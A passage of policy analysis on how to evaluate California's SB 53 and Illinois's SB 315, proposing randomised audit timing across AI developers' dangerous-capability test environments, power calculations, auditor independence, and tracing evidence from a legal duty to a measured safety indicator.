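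According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the California report that led to SB 53 proposed trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. The paper argues that SB 53 should generate evidence for future policy. That would require an evaluator with access to more than the yearly totals. The state could give a university or an independent agency confidential access to the individual incident reports, on condition that it publishes only its analysis.

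### Randomising parts of an audit

Because there are only six companies, officials could randomise smaller units within them. Suppose the six companies together have 60 closed environments for testing dangerous skills. Auditors inspect 30 of these, chosen at random, in the first half of the year and the other 30 in the second half. At midyear, a separate team checks all 60 for serious faults without knowing which ones the auditors have inspected.

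If audits reduce the share of environments with a serious fault from 40% to 10%, about 30 environments in each group are enough to detect the effect with 80% power. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would take nearly 80 in each group. A sensible company will apply what it learns from one environment to the rest, so the measured effect would be smaller than the true one. The evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing faults that are specific to one environment, such as an internet connection left on by mistake.

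This works even if every company is audited, because only the order is random. SB 315 requires developers to hire their own auditors, so Illinois would need the developers' cooperation. Randomizing the order would be easier in California if legislators adopt the proposal to have the state assign auditors. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If the state also assigned auditors at random, an evaluator could check whether auditors who depend most on a company's business find fewer faults.

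### From a legal duty to a changed indicator

Even a well-designed comparison doesn't show how a law had its effect, so the evaluator should look for evidence of each step from the legal duty to the indicator. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call team received a security alert but let the test continue. An auditor under SB 315 might find that another company also allows staff to dismiss such an alert without stopping the run.

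| Step | Evidence that it happened | What would count against crediting the law |
|---|---|---|
| The audit identifies the problem | A dated recommendation in the auditor's report | The company's own staff had already recommended the same change |
| The company changes its practice | A new procedure, and logs showing that alerts now stop the run | The company changed the procedure before the audit, or ignores it in practice |
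| The indicator improves | Less time between the first alert and the end of the run | The time was already falling, or fell equally at companies that made no change |

If each of the three steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole explanation is about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The evaluator should therefore spend the most effort on the weakest step, which is often showing that the company would not have made the change anyway.

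Companies leave some evidence of why they changed their safety practices. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety plan to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. But the developer writes that explanation for the public and may prefer to credit its own judgement. Budget requests, meeting notes and engineers' task lists from the time are more convincing, especially if they mention a legal deadline or show that managers had rejected the same safeguard before the law passed. An auditor with legal access could read them. The evaluator should also ask for records of safeguards that the company considered and dropped, because time spent on the law's paperwork may have delayed more useful work.
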